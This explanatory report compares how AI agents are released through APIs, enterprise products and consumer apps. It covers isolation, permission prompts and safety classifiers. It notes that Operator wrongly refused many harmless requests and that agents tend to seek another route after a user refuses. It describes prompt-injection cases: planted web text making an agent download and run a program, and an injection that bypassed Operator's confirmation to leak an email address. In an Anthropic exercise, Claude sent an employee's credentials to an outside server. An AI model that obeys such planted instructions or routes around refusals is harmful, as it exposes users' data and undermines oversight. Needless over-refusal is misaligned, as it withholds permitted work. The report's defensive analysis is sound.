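# Releasing AI agents through an API, an enterprise product or a consumer app: effects on responsibility, misuse and monitoring

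## What is a deployment surface, and what does choosing one decide?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. The companies that train the underlying models release agents in three main forms, called deployment surfaces. A developer API lets a programmer's own software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. An enterprise product is a finished agent bought by an organisation, whose administrators set its limits. A consumer app is a finished agent that an individual signs up for and uses directly. The same capability often reaches people through all three, but the choice of surface affects who has to build the safeguards, who can misuse the agent and how much of its work the company that trained the model can see.

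Every agent is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened its API in 2023, a programmer sent a prompt and got back only a completion. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), programmers turned this into an agent by building a loop in which their software prompts the model for the next step, runs the tool named in the output, feeds the result back and repeats. For example, someone who wants a cheap train ticket types the request once. The model's first output might be an instruction to open a timetable page, the next to fill in a date, and so on until the ticket is in the basket. Engineers call the looping software a harness or scaffolding. The runtime is the software and machine on which the actions happen, which may be the user's laptop or a temporary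 container in a data centre.

How much of this a system needs to count as an agent is a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions. The system must do most of a task with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row without help. It must be able to change things in its environment, and it must handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.

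An agent reads web pages, emails and files as it works, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read and the agent follows them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-sharing site, that can pass every malware check and still load a README file containing malicious instructions into the model's input. One defence is a safety classifier, a separate and often small, fast model that checks requests, outputs or actions for signs of misuse. It can also inspect what a tool returns before the main model reads it. Neither training nor classifiers stop every attack. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

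### Who controls which layer

A working agent has several layers besides the model and its runtime. The system prompt is text that the model receives before any task, and it sets the model's role and rules. Tools determine what the agent can access or change. User identity is the account and credentials under which the agent acts. Logs record what it did, and terms of use set out what each party has promised the other.

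Choosing a surface mostly means dividing these layers among different people. The model company trains and serves the model. On an API, a builder (a business or programmer) makes its own product on top of the model, and the end user who gives the agent its task may never deal with the model company. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's products usually divide the layers as follows.

| Layer | Developer API | Enterprise product | Consumer app |
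|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model company trains it; builder picks which one to call | Model company; administrators may set the default | Model company; user may pick from those on offer |
| Standing instructions | Builder | Model company, with the customer's additions | Model company, with the user's additions |
| Tools | Builder | Model company supplies them; administrators allow or block them | Model company supplies them; user connects accounts and folders |
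| Runtime | Builder, unless it rents one from the model company | Model company's cloud or staff computers; administrators restrict network access | Model company's cloud or the user's device |
| User identity | Builder knows the end user; model company sees the builder's key | Customer manages staff accounts | Model company holds the account |
| Logs | Builder keeps its own; model company usually keeps requests and outputs for a limited time | Model company stores them; administrators can retrieve many of them | Model company stores them; user sees their own history |
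| Terms of use | Commercial terms with the builder, which sets terms for its end users | Commercial terms with the organisation | Consumer terms with the individual |

The developer remains responsible for the model on every deployment surface, but a builder using an API can end up responsible for nearly everything else. This happened when Anthropic first offered "computer use", the ability to operate a computer from screenshots, in October 2024. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* entry, customers got the model and some demonstration code but no scaffolding. Anthropic advised them to run the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) rather than on their own PC. The index found no restrictions on who could be a customer.

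OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a consumer product, was at the other end. As Staufer and colleagues describe it, OpenAI controlled the model and the scaffolding, ran the agent on a virtual computer it hosted, and had the agent ask for approval at steps such as a checkout. Agents from HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, fall in between. HubSpot supplies the platform, while the business customer fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need approval, and neither can fully see what the other has contributed.

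The same survey found that consumer agents tend to come with guardrails built in, while platforms for building agents often offer them as optional modules. This evidence is limited because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents. They found no public information on 69 of 104 safety-related items for enterprise agents, compared with 42 of 96 for chat agents, so some of the apparent difference in guardrails may reflect what companies choose to publish.

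The runtime row is the least settled. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes an API product in which the builder defines the instructions and tools, and Anthropic provides the loop and, by default, the machine. The builder can still choose to host the machine, but a builder on an API no longer necessarily runs the computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has moved in a similar direction. In Anthropic's account of May 2026, it ran on the user's desktop, with its code confined to a virtual machine there. By October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new sessions ran in Anthropic's cloud by default.

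### Where the categories blur

Claude Code is a coding agent that works in a programmer's own files. Programmers can log in to the same program with a personal subscription, an enterprise seat or an API key, and the login determines which data rules apply. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* policy, programmers on a personal plan have consumer terms and choose whether Anthropic may train models on their sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Company seats and API keys have commercial terms, under which Anthropic does not train on the sessions unless the customer opts in. It keeps this data for 30 days by default, but some customers can arrange zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store requests and outputs after processing them. Commercial terms therefore cover a hobbyist with an API key but not an employee who uses a personal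 subscription at work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in much the same way, and the login also changes what the agent can do. According to the mid-2026 edition of OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, people who signed in with an API key got new models later than subscribers and had no cloud features, such as automatic code review on GitHub. Enterprise customers also got audit logs and role-based permissions. Under OpenAI's *Access tokens* scheme, an automated run can also act as the employee who created the token, with the run then appearing in the employer's governance records.

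Cloud resellers add another party. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude models to their cloud customers, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* page lists the data processor for each service, meaning the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic is the processor on Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud offers two versions, one with Google as the processor and one with Anthropic. A developer who chooses among these services on price or convenience therefore also decides which company holds the records.

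Some agents belong to two surfaces at once. HubSpot's agents run only on OpenAI's models, so HubSpot is a builder to OpenAI and an enterprise vendor to its own customers. The distinction between a chatbot and an agent is also becoming less clear in consumer apps. In late 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat on its paid personal plans, so that the software determines whether a user's request calls for a quick answer or a longer task. Staufer and colleagues had already pointed out that, with such designs, people may not anticipate when a request will set off actions in the real world.

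A model company's internal use is also a deployment, and limits on outside access do not affect it. Anthropic explained in an article that Claude Mythos Preview had been too risky to release in April 2026. In the same article, it said it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

### From GPT-3 to agents

The debate about deployment surfaces began as a debate about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out. OpenAI saw no significant misuse, and later said in a comment to a US government agency that this had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

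OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, and offered it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for research. The model was too large and expensive for most organisations to run, so a hosted service would make it available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, because a company can cut off access to a service but cannot recall a published file. Commercial interest and caution both favoured an API, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision.

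*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) generalizes this practice. The developer offers a controlled interaction with the system, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting round the controls by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The alternative is to publish some parts of a system and withhold others, and Shevlane illustrates its weakness with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either get no text or find substitute code online and get everything. Shevlane argues that, with know-how of this kind, there is no point at which people know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

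Shevlane accepts the objection that structured access concentrates power in the model companies by default, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. On this view, publishing the weights lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what anyone else does with it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options for releasing a model on a six-step scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Hosted access means using the model through the company's own interface, as with ChatGPT. API access lets outsiders examine the model more closely and build on it, while the company can still track users and limit their request rate. Enterprise products and consumer apps are both forms of hosted access, so the three surfaces occupy two neighbouring steps on the scale.

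*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. Anyone could download Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but running it took at least $200,000 worth of chips. An easy interface makes a model accessible to people with no technical training, some of whom mean harm. An API may therefore expose more of what a model can do, while a consumer app puts it within reach of far more people, and it isn't obvious in advance which leads to more misuse.

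All of this thinking developed around systems that produced text or images, which a person then had to do something with. The constraints OpenAI suggested to builders in 2020 reflect that: content filters, limits on input and output length, topic restrictions and a human in the loop. An agent can do damage directly, by deleting files or sending data to the wrong place. It also needs somewhere to run the code it writes, credentials for the systems it works in and a record detailed enough to reconstruct an hour of unsupervised activity. Anthropic lists these needs among the problems that separate a prototype from a working product. Its article promotes a service that handles them for customers, but someone has to handle them on every surface. In 2020 the choice between an app and an API mainly decided who could send text to a model and what they could build with the replies, but for agents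 it often also decides who holds the credentials.

### Three decisions that usually arrive together

Choosing a surface is one of three decisions that affect how safe a release is, though people often talk as if it were the only one. The second is eligibility, which can range from anyone with a payment card to only those whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The third is how strict the safeguards are. Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the choice among hosted access, an API and a download, since a company can gate any of them. Shevlane similarly distinguishes controls in the software from controls in the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses could add a safeguard by removing medical text from its training data, or could leave the model unchanged and restrict eligibility by turning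 away customers who want it for diagnosis. Either measure could apply on any surface.

In practice companies tend to change all three at once. OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API, admitted only approved customers to a private beta and required a review before any application went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was and who its end users would be. If there had been little misuse in those first months, nobody could have told whether the API, the short customer list or the reviews were responsible. The Codex logins raise a similar problem, because a difference in misuse between subscribers and API users might come from the newer models that subscribers had.

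Anthropic's most capable recent models make it easier to separate the choice of model from the choice of safeguards and audience. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model more broadly. Anthropic also applies one safeguard across surfaces. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on June 9, 2026, requires every platform that offers these models to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, though some organisations qualify for a separate arrangement. Anthropic says this is because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, show up only across many requests.

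Even this uniform rule affected customers differently. Nothing changed for consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept that data. Only organisations with zero data retention had to give something up. Storage also differs, as Anthropic holds the records from its own API, while those from Amazon Bedrock stay inside Amazon's cloud.

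## Who should run the computer the agent acts on?

Anthropic and OpenAI first released computer use, which lets an agent work in ordinary software without a special connection to each program, to different groups of people. In October 2024, Anthropic offered it to programmers through its API, and they had to supply the computer. In January 2025, OpenAI offered nearly the same capability to ChatGPT subscribers on a $200-a-month plan, as a product called Operator, which worked in a web browser on OpenAI's servers. The models and prices also differed, so this is not a controlled experiment. But both agents ran the same loop of screenshots and clicks, so comparing how each handles the same task can show who controls what.

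### One form, filled in twice

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the example of an agent filling in a form with data from a spreadsheet and the web. According to the March 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Computer use* documentation, the builder's program sends the task and the screen size to the API. The model might first return a request for a screenshot, which the program takes and sends back. The model then works out how many pixels across and down the form's first box is, and returns a request to click there.

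The model's request has no effect on the computer until the builder's program turns it into a real click, on a machine the builder runs. The program then takes another screenshot to show the model the result. This repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a limit that the builder set. The programmer Willison (2024) wrote "You provide the computer" in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* on the day the beta came out. The builder therefore also controls what happens between a request to click "Submit" and the click itself. Its program can check the request against a list of permitted actions, show it to a person, discard it or carry it out without any check.

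With Operator, OpenAI's software took the screenshots and made the clicks, while the user watched the browser from the ChatGPT website. Willison writes in *3 posts tagged “openai-operator”* (2025) that the user could also take control, as OpenAI staff did in a demonstration to enter card details.

| | Anthropic's API beta | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the screenshot | Builder's program | OpenAI's software |
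| Makes the click | Builder's program | OpenAI's software |
| Can pause the run | Builder's program; end user only if the builder provides a way | User, by taking control; OpenAI's software, automatically |
| Asks for confirmation | Builder's program, if the builder adds that step; sometimes the model | The model, which OpenAI trained and instructed to ask |
| Checks screens for prompt injection | Anthropic's classifiers (by March 2025), unless the builder opts out | A separate OpenAI monitor that can stop the run |
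| Limits which websites the agent can open | Builder | OpenAI |

Anthropic receives every screenshot because the model has to read it, so it can check for problems even on a computer it doesn't run. But it doesn't control the mouse on that computer. When its classifiers flag a screenshot, they steer the model to ask the user before taking the next action. This helps little in an automated system with no user present, and Anthropic will turn the classifiers off if the builders of such a system ask.

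### Anthropic's case for releasing early

Anthropic bases the safeguards a model needs on its AI Safety Level, which rises with the model's potential for catastrophic harm. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at Level 2. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that it was better to introduce computer use at that level than to add it for the first time to a model at Level 3 or 4, because the company could find problems while the stakes were low. Anthropic also argued that computer use mostly let a model apply skills it already had, so the main concerns were present-day harms such as spam and fraud.

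The model also performed poorly, completing 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work on which people score 70 to 75%. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks and built classifiers to detect when someone was using the capability and whether harm was occurring. Because the US election was two weeks away, Anthropic also monitored election-related requests and steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

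This is a reasonable argument about timing, but it would have supported an early consumer app just as well. Anthropic said it started with developers because it wanted their feedback. The safety level is also a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection, since even a clumsy agent does damage if it follows one bad instruction. Anthropic named this risk and told beta users to take precautions. Soon afterwards, as Willison noted, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could get the agent to download and run a program. A builder using a disposable container with nothing of value in it would only have to restart it, but the damage could be much worse on a work laptop. Anthropic had no way of knowing which one a given builder was using.

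### What OpenAI could enforce in its own browser

Running the browser gave OpenAI more places to intervene. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) groups risks by whether they come from the user, the model or a website.

OpenAI trained Operator's model to refuse harmful requests from users and blocked some websites outright. The model refused 97% of an internal set of harmful tasks, such as buying illicit goods. This caution also made Operator refuse many harmless requests. It accepted only 55% of those in OpenAI's standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model underneath it.

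OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model request the user's confirmation before it finished any action with outside effects, such as a purchase. On 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, the model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that this reduced risk by about 90%. If OpenAI based that figure on the 92%, it is optimistic, because users would have to spot the mistake every time they are asked, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

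In a synthetic test, the model refused 94% of high-stakes tasks, such as banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user went idle or left the page.

OpenAI tested the agent on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 62% of them. Instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the final version reduced it to 23%, though on review OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. A separate monitor that read the screen as the agent worked missed one of 77 attacks and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. When testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, without users having to install anything.

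OpenAI wrote these tests itself, partly from attacks it already knew about, and asked its outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm. In February 2025 Rehberger found a way around Operator's confirmation step. Operator usually asked the user before submitting a form, but some web pages send text to their server as it is typed. As Willison recounts, planted instructions led Operator to copy a private email address from an account the user was logged in to and type it into such a page, which sent the address without a form submission for the user to confirm.

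### The same model without OpenAI's browser

On March 11, 2025, OpenAI opened Operator's model to selected API developers as a research preview. It added a section to the system card on the risks that the API introduced, none of which required a change to the model. Developers could run the agent outside a browser, where it was less reliable, completing 38.1% of the OSWorld tasks. They could rewrite the system message, which made it easier to persuade the model to do things it would otherwise refuse. An injected instruction could do more damage on someone's own operating system than in a hosted browser, and the agent could encounter one in more places. Developers could also automate spam or fraud at greater volume.

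OpenAI supplied a ready-made container, expanded its monitoring for jailbreaks and large-scale misuse, and carried over Operator's checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites. Watch mode and the take-control button were part of OpenAI's own interface, so developers who wanted them had to build their own.

The checks that carried over also worked differently. In Operator, the monitor stopped the browser, while on the API, a requested action could arrive with a warning, and OpenAI's server would reject the builder's next message until the builder's program acknowledged it. OpenAI can't ensure that a person reads the warning before the program acknowledges it. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer running the agent directly on Windows asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it. *Drive a browser with OpenAI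 Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that rents out browsers for agents, includes starter code that acknowledges every warning automatically. Steel tells builders to turn this off in production and have a person approve each warning.

Operator and the API diverged further on May 23, 2025, when OpenAI moved Operator to a version of its newer o3 model and left the API on GPT-4o. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported modest gains on most measures. The new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the relevant cases, up from 92%, and for every financial transaction in the test. Prompt injections succeeded in 20% of the test scenarios, down from 23%, and the model wrongly refused 13% of harmless requests, down from 30%.

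The largest reported gain was on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, where the score rose from 0.37 to 0.97. The starting figure may be wrong, because the January system card gives 0.37 for ordinary GPT-4o and 0.66 for Operator, although OpenAI labelled the metric differently in the two documents. Even from 0.66 the improvement is substantial, but it went to Operator rather than the API. OpenAI had warned two months earlier that jailbreaks were a bigger danger on the API, where builders can change the system message. However, o3 was also the more capable model, and keeping it in Operator kept that capability away from anyone hoping to automate fraud. OpenAI gave no reason for limiting o3 to Operator.

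### The duties that builders take on

In the March 2025 documentation, Anthropic suggests that builders take four precautions:

- Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with few privileges.
- Keep passwords and other sensitive data away from the model.
- Restrict internet access to a list of approved domains.
- Have a person confirm consequential actions, such as payments or agreeing to terms of service.

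Anthropic also asks builders to tell their end users about the risks and get their consent before turning the capability on. Most of this is advice, but Anthropic firmly prohibits using the agent to break the law or its usage policy.

OpenAI has since given builders much more detailed guidance. Its guide states that the user should personally carry out the last step of a password change, and that the builder's application should ask the user immediately before the agent deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. Permission in the original request can be enough for logging in to a site the user named or uploading a file. The guide also states that "the model's request to act is not user permission". It treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, which covers the gap that Rehberger found in Operator. OpenAI could build such a rule into its own product, but on the API each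 builder has to write the code that applies it.

### Protecting the machine and protecting the account

The argument for starting with developers is that they are more likely to know how to isolate an agent. Willison ran the first beta in Anthropic's container within hours of its release, but the programmer on OpenAI's forum had the agent working directly in Windows and wanted to remove the warnings. These two examples don't show how common either practice is, and neither company has published figures on how many builders isolate their agents. End users are also exposed once a builder puts the agent in a public product. They may know no more about containers than Operator's subscribers did, and their protection depends on how closely the builder followed the advice.

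A hosted browser gives everyone the same isolation, and an agent that goes wrong can't reach the files on the user's laptop. But much of what people want an agent to do happens in their accounts, and isolating the browser doesn't protect an account that is open inside it. The agent can still send an email the user didn't want sent. Operator increased this risk by keeping users logged in between sessions unless they cleared the browser's cookies. Willison recommended a fresh session for each task, which makes the consumer responsible for a security precaution again.

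A builder who runs the agent on their own machine may not have isolated it or arranged for a person to check risky steps. A hosted browser is dependably isolated, and most of the remaining risk comes from the accounts that users open in it. For a task that needs no log-in, such as testing a website, a competent builder's container is about as safe as OpenAI's browser. For tasks inside real accounts, confirmations and monitoring matter more than isolation, and a company that runs the browser can apply them to every user. That favours hosting for the public, provided the safeguards work about as well as the tests suggest.

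### How companies offer computer use in late 2026

The models behind those early scores are now outdated. OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4o-based API model for shutdown on July 23, 2026, according to a *Deprecation notice* on its forum. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists computer use as a built-in feature of GPT-5.4, which reached the API in March 2026.

Builders on OpenAI's API can now choose to run the computer themselves or rent one from a partner. In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), for example, the desktop belongs to a third company, Daytona. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service in which OpenAI runs the loop as well, and on September 29 OpenAI added a browser that it hosts. The builder's application still handles sign-in and approves which websites the agent may visit. But the service keeps session data and doesn't offer zero data retention, even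 to builders who supply their own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation.

Anthropic has kept closer to its original arrangement. According to the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the builder's program still runs every action, although the newest version of the tool is no longer labelled beta on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic can supply the machine in its Claude Managed Agents service, but that service doesn't include computer use. Because the builder stores the screenshots, customers can use the tool with zero data retention.

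It has also become harder for a builder to step in between actions. In 2024 the model usually requested one action at a time. Claude can now return several together, such as a click, some typing and another click. Because a batch can complete a whole procedure, Anthropic tells builders who want human confirmation to check before each action. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write a script that operates the screen. One script can contain many actions, so a person who approves it may also be approving the final "Submit". OpenAI advises enforcing permissions in the runtime itself, which only the party running the machine can do.

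Consumer products have moved onto people's own computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which adopted Operator's style of browsing in July 2025, still used a virtual computer (Kim, 2026). By June 2026, Tech Jack Solutions reported, Codex could operate Windows and Mac desktops while the user approved its actions from a phone. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a beta for personal subscribers in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, with no setup beyond switching it on. In 2024, Anthropic had advised programmers to run the same capability in a virtual machine.

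## How much supervision can the user be expected to give?

A permission prompt only helps if the person reading it can tell a safe action from a dangerous one. Programmers can often judge a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but most office workers can't. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic therefore recommends matching the strength of an agent's isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. The company's three main products do this in different ways.

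### Three products and their users

On claude.ai, the chat website and app, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container disappears when the session ends. The user doesn't need to know anything about the code. Before launch, Anthropic worried most about its own infrastructure, because code that escaped the container might reach company systems or another customer's session. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't access files on the user's computer.

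Claude Code needs access to the user's files to be useful. At launch, the agent could read freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user was a developer who could read shell commands and already installed software from untrusted sources several times a week. Within weeks, though, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. It then added an optional sandbox that uses the operating system to block changes outside the project folder and turns off network access by default.

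Cowork's users are much less likely to read code. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder, and argues that an office worker shouldn't have to judge it. The first version of Cowork therefore ran in a virtual machine that could see only the folder the user had chosen, and passwords stayed outside the machine. The user could not override these limits by approving an action. The user only had to decide which folder to share, which most people can do sensibly.

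| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The programmer's files, command line and network, with tighter limits in the sandbox | A virtual machine and the shared folder |
| What the user must understand | Nothing about the code | Shell commands | Which folder to share |
| What a failure can damage | The container, or Anthropic's systems if code escapes | The project folder, and anything else the programmer lets the agent change | The shared folder |

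Connected accounts, such as email, extend what the agent can reach in all three. Isolation doesn't protect those accounts, as with Operator's hosted browser. Anthropic notes this limit in its safety guidance for Cowork's cloud sessions.

The desktop version of Cowork has also become less isolated. A fault in the virtual machine used to make the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside it. According to Anthropic's description of the desktop design, code still runs in the virtual machine, but the agent reads and writes files in shared folders from outside, under the application's permission rules. Users still see some prompts, and Claude must get their explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file.

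### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they were careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them. The approval rate also leaves out people who had stopped receiving prompts. It had reached 97% by August 2026, but a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

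In a more direct test reported in the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made testers less vigilant, but most missed the danger even when they were fresh. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. However, they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

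One reason for the misses is that prompts often show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

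Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either, since agents tend to look for another route, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The study also suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or deadline pressure, so a system that learns from them could misread a tired user's approvals as trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

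A prompt also has to appear before the agent takes the risky action. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before running the code.

People without a software background can do better when the question is in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven on average. The rate in Anthropic's experiment was only 13.6%, but the two aren't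 directly comparable because Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and the actions were milder. Some participants may also have allowed actions because they welcomed the extra help. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

Yan also tested whether people could make these decisions in advance. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison, but the rules clearly didn't spare users many decisions.

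Users seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are probably about the quality of the plan rather than its safety. Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting requires a user who is watching and can recognise when a task has gone wrong, and neither is likely when an office worker leaves an agent running in the background.

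### Replacing the prompts

Sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because actions that stay inside a safe boundary don't need separate approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the boundary has to cover both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox.

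The 84% figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. An agent in the sandbox can still ruin the work in the project folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and connected servers run directly on the computer.

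Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's other replacement, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what was flagged.

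The claim that auto mode's classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go further than the user wanted, is based on only 52 examples. Anthropic took them from its employees' sessions, choosing actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed about nine (17%), but with so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

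In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. One asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a system that also held other people's jobs with similar names. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. The classifier still missed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did review.

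Ji and colleagues deliberately made their test hard and put files that controlled live jobs and services inside the project folder. In ordinary programming, a bad edit is usually easy to undo. So neither 81% nor 17% is a miss rate for everyday work. But the result does identify a task that is hard to hand over to a classifier. It can recognise a command that destroys data, but often only the user knows which data they were entitled to destroy.

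The classifier compares favourably with manual approval when the danger is obvious. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

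On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its personal and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. A later release starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

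*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, criticises the choice this leaves users between answering a stream of prompts and accepting an automatic reviewer they may have little control over. For most people the reviewer is probably the better option, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. A careful expert working on a live database still has good reason to keep the prompts.

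### Two leaks that the model did not prevent

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup, but one step told Claude to copy the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

Claude's training and classifiers rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had given the instruction. A permission prompt would have gone to the same person the email had just fooled. A limit on the runtime doesn't require anyone to judge the user's intentions. If the agent can't open the credentials file or contact an unknown server, the theft fails regardless of who typed the instruction.

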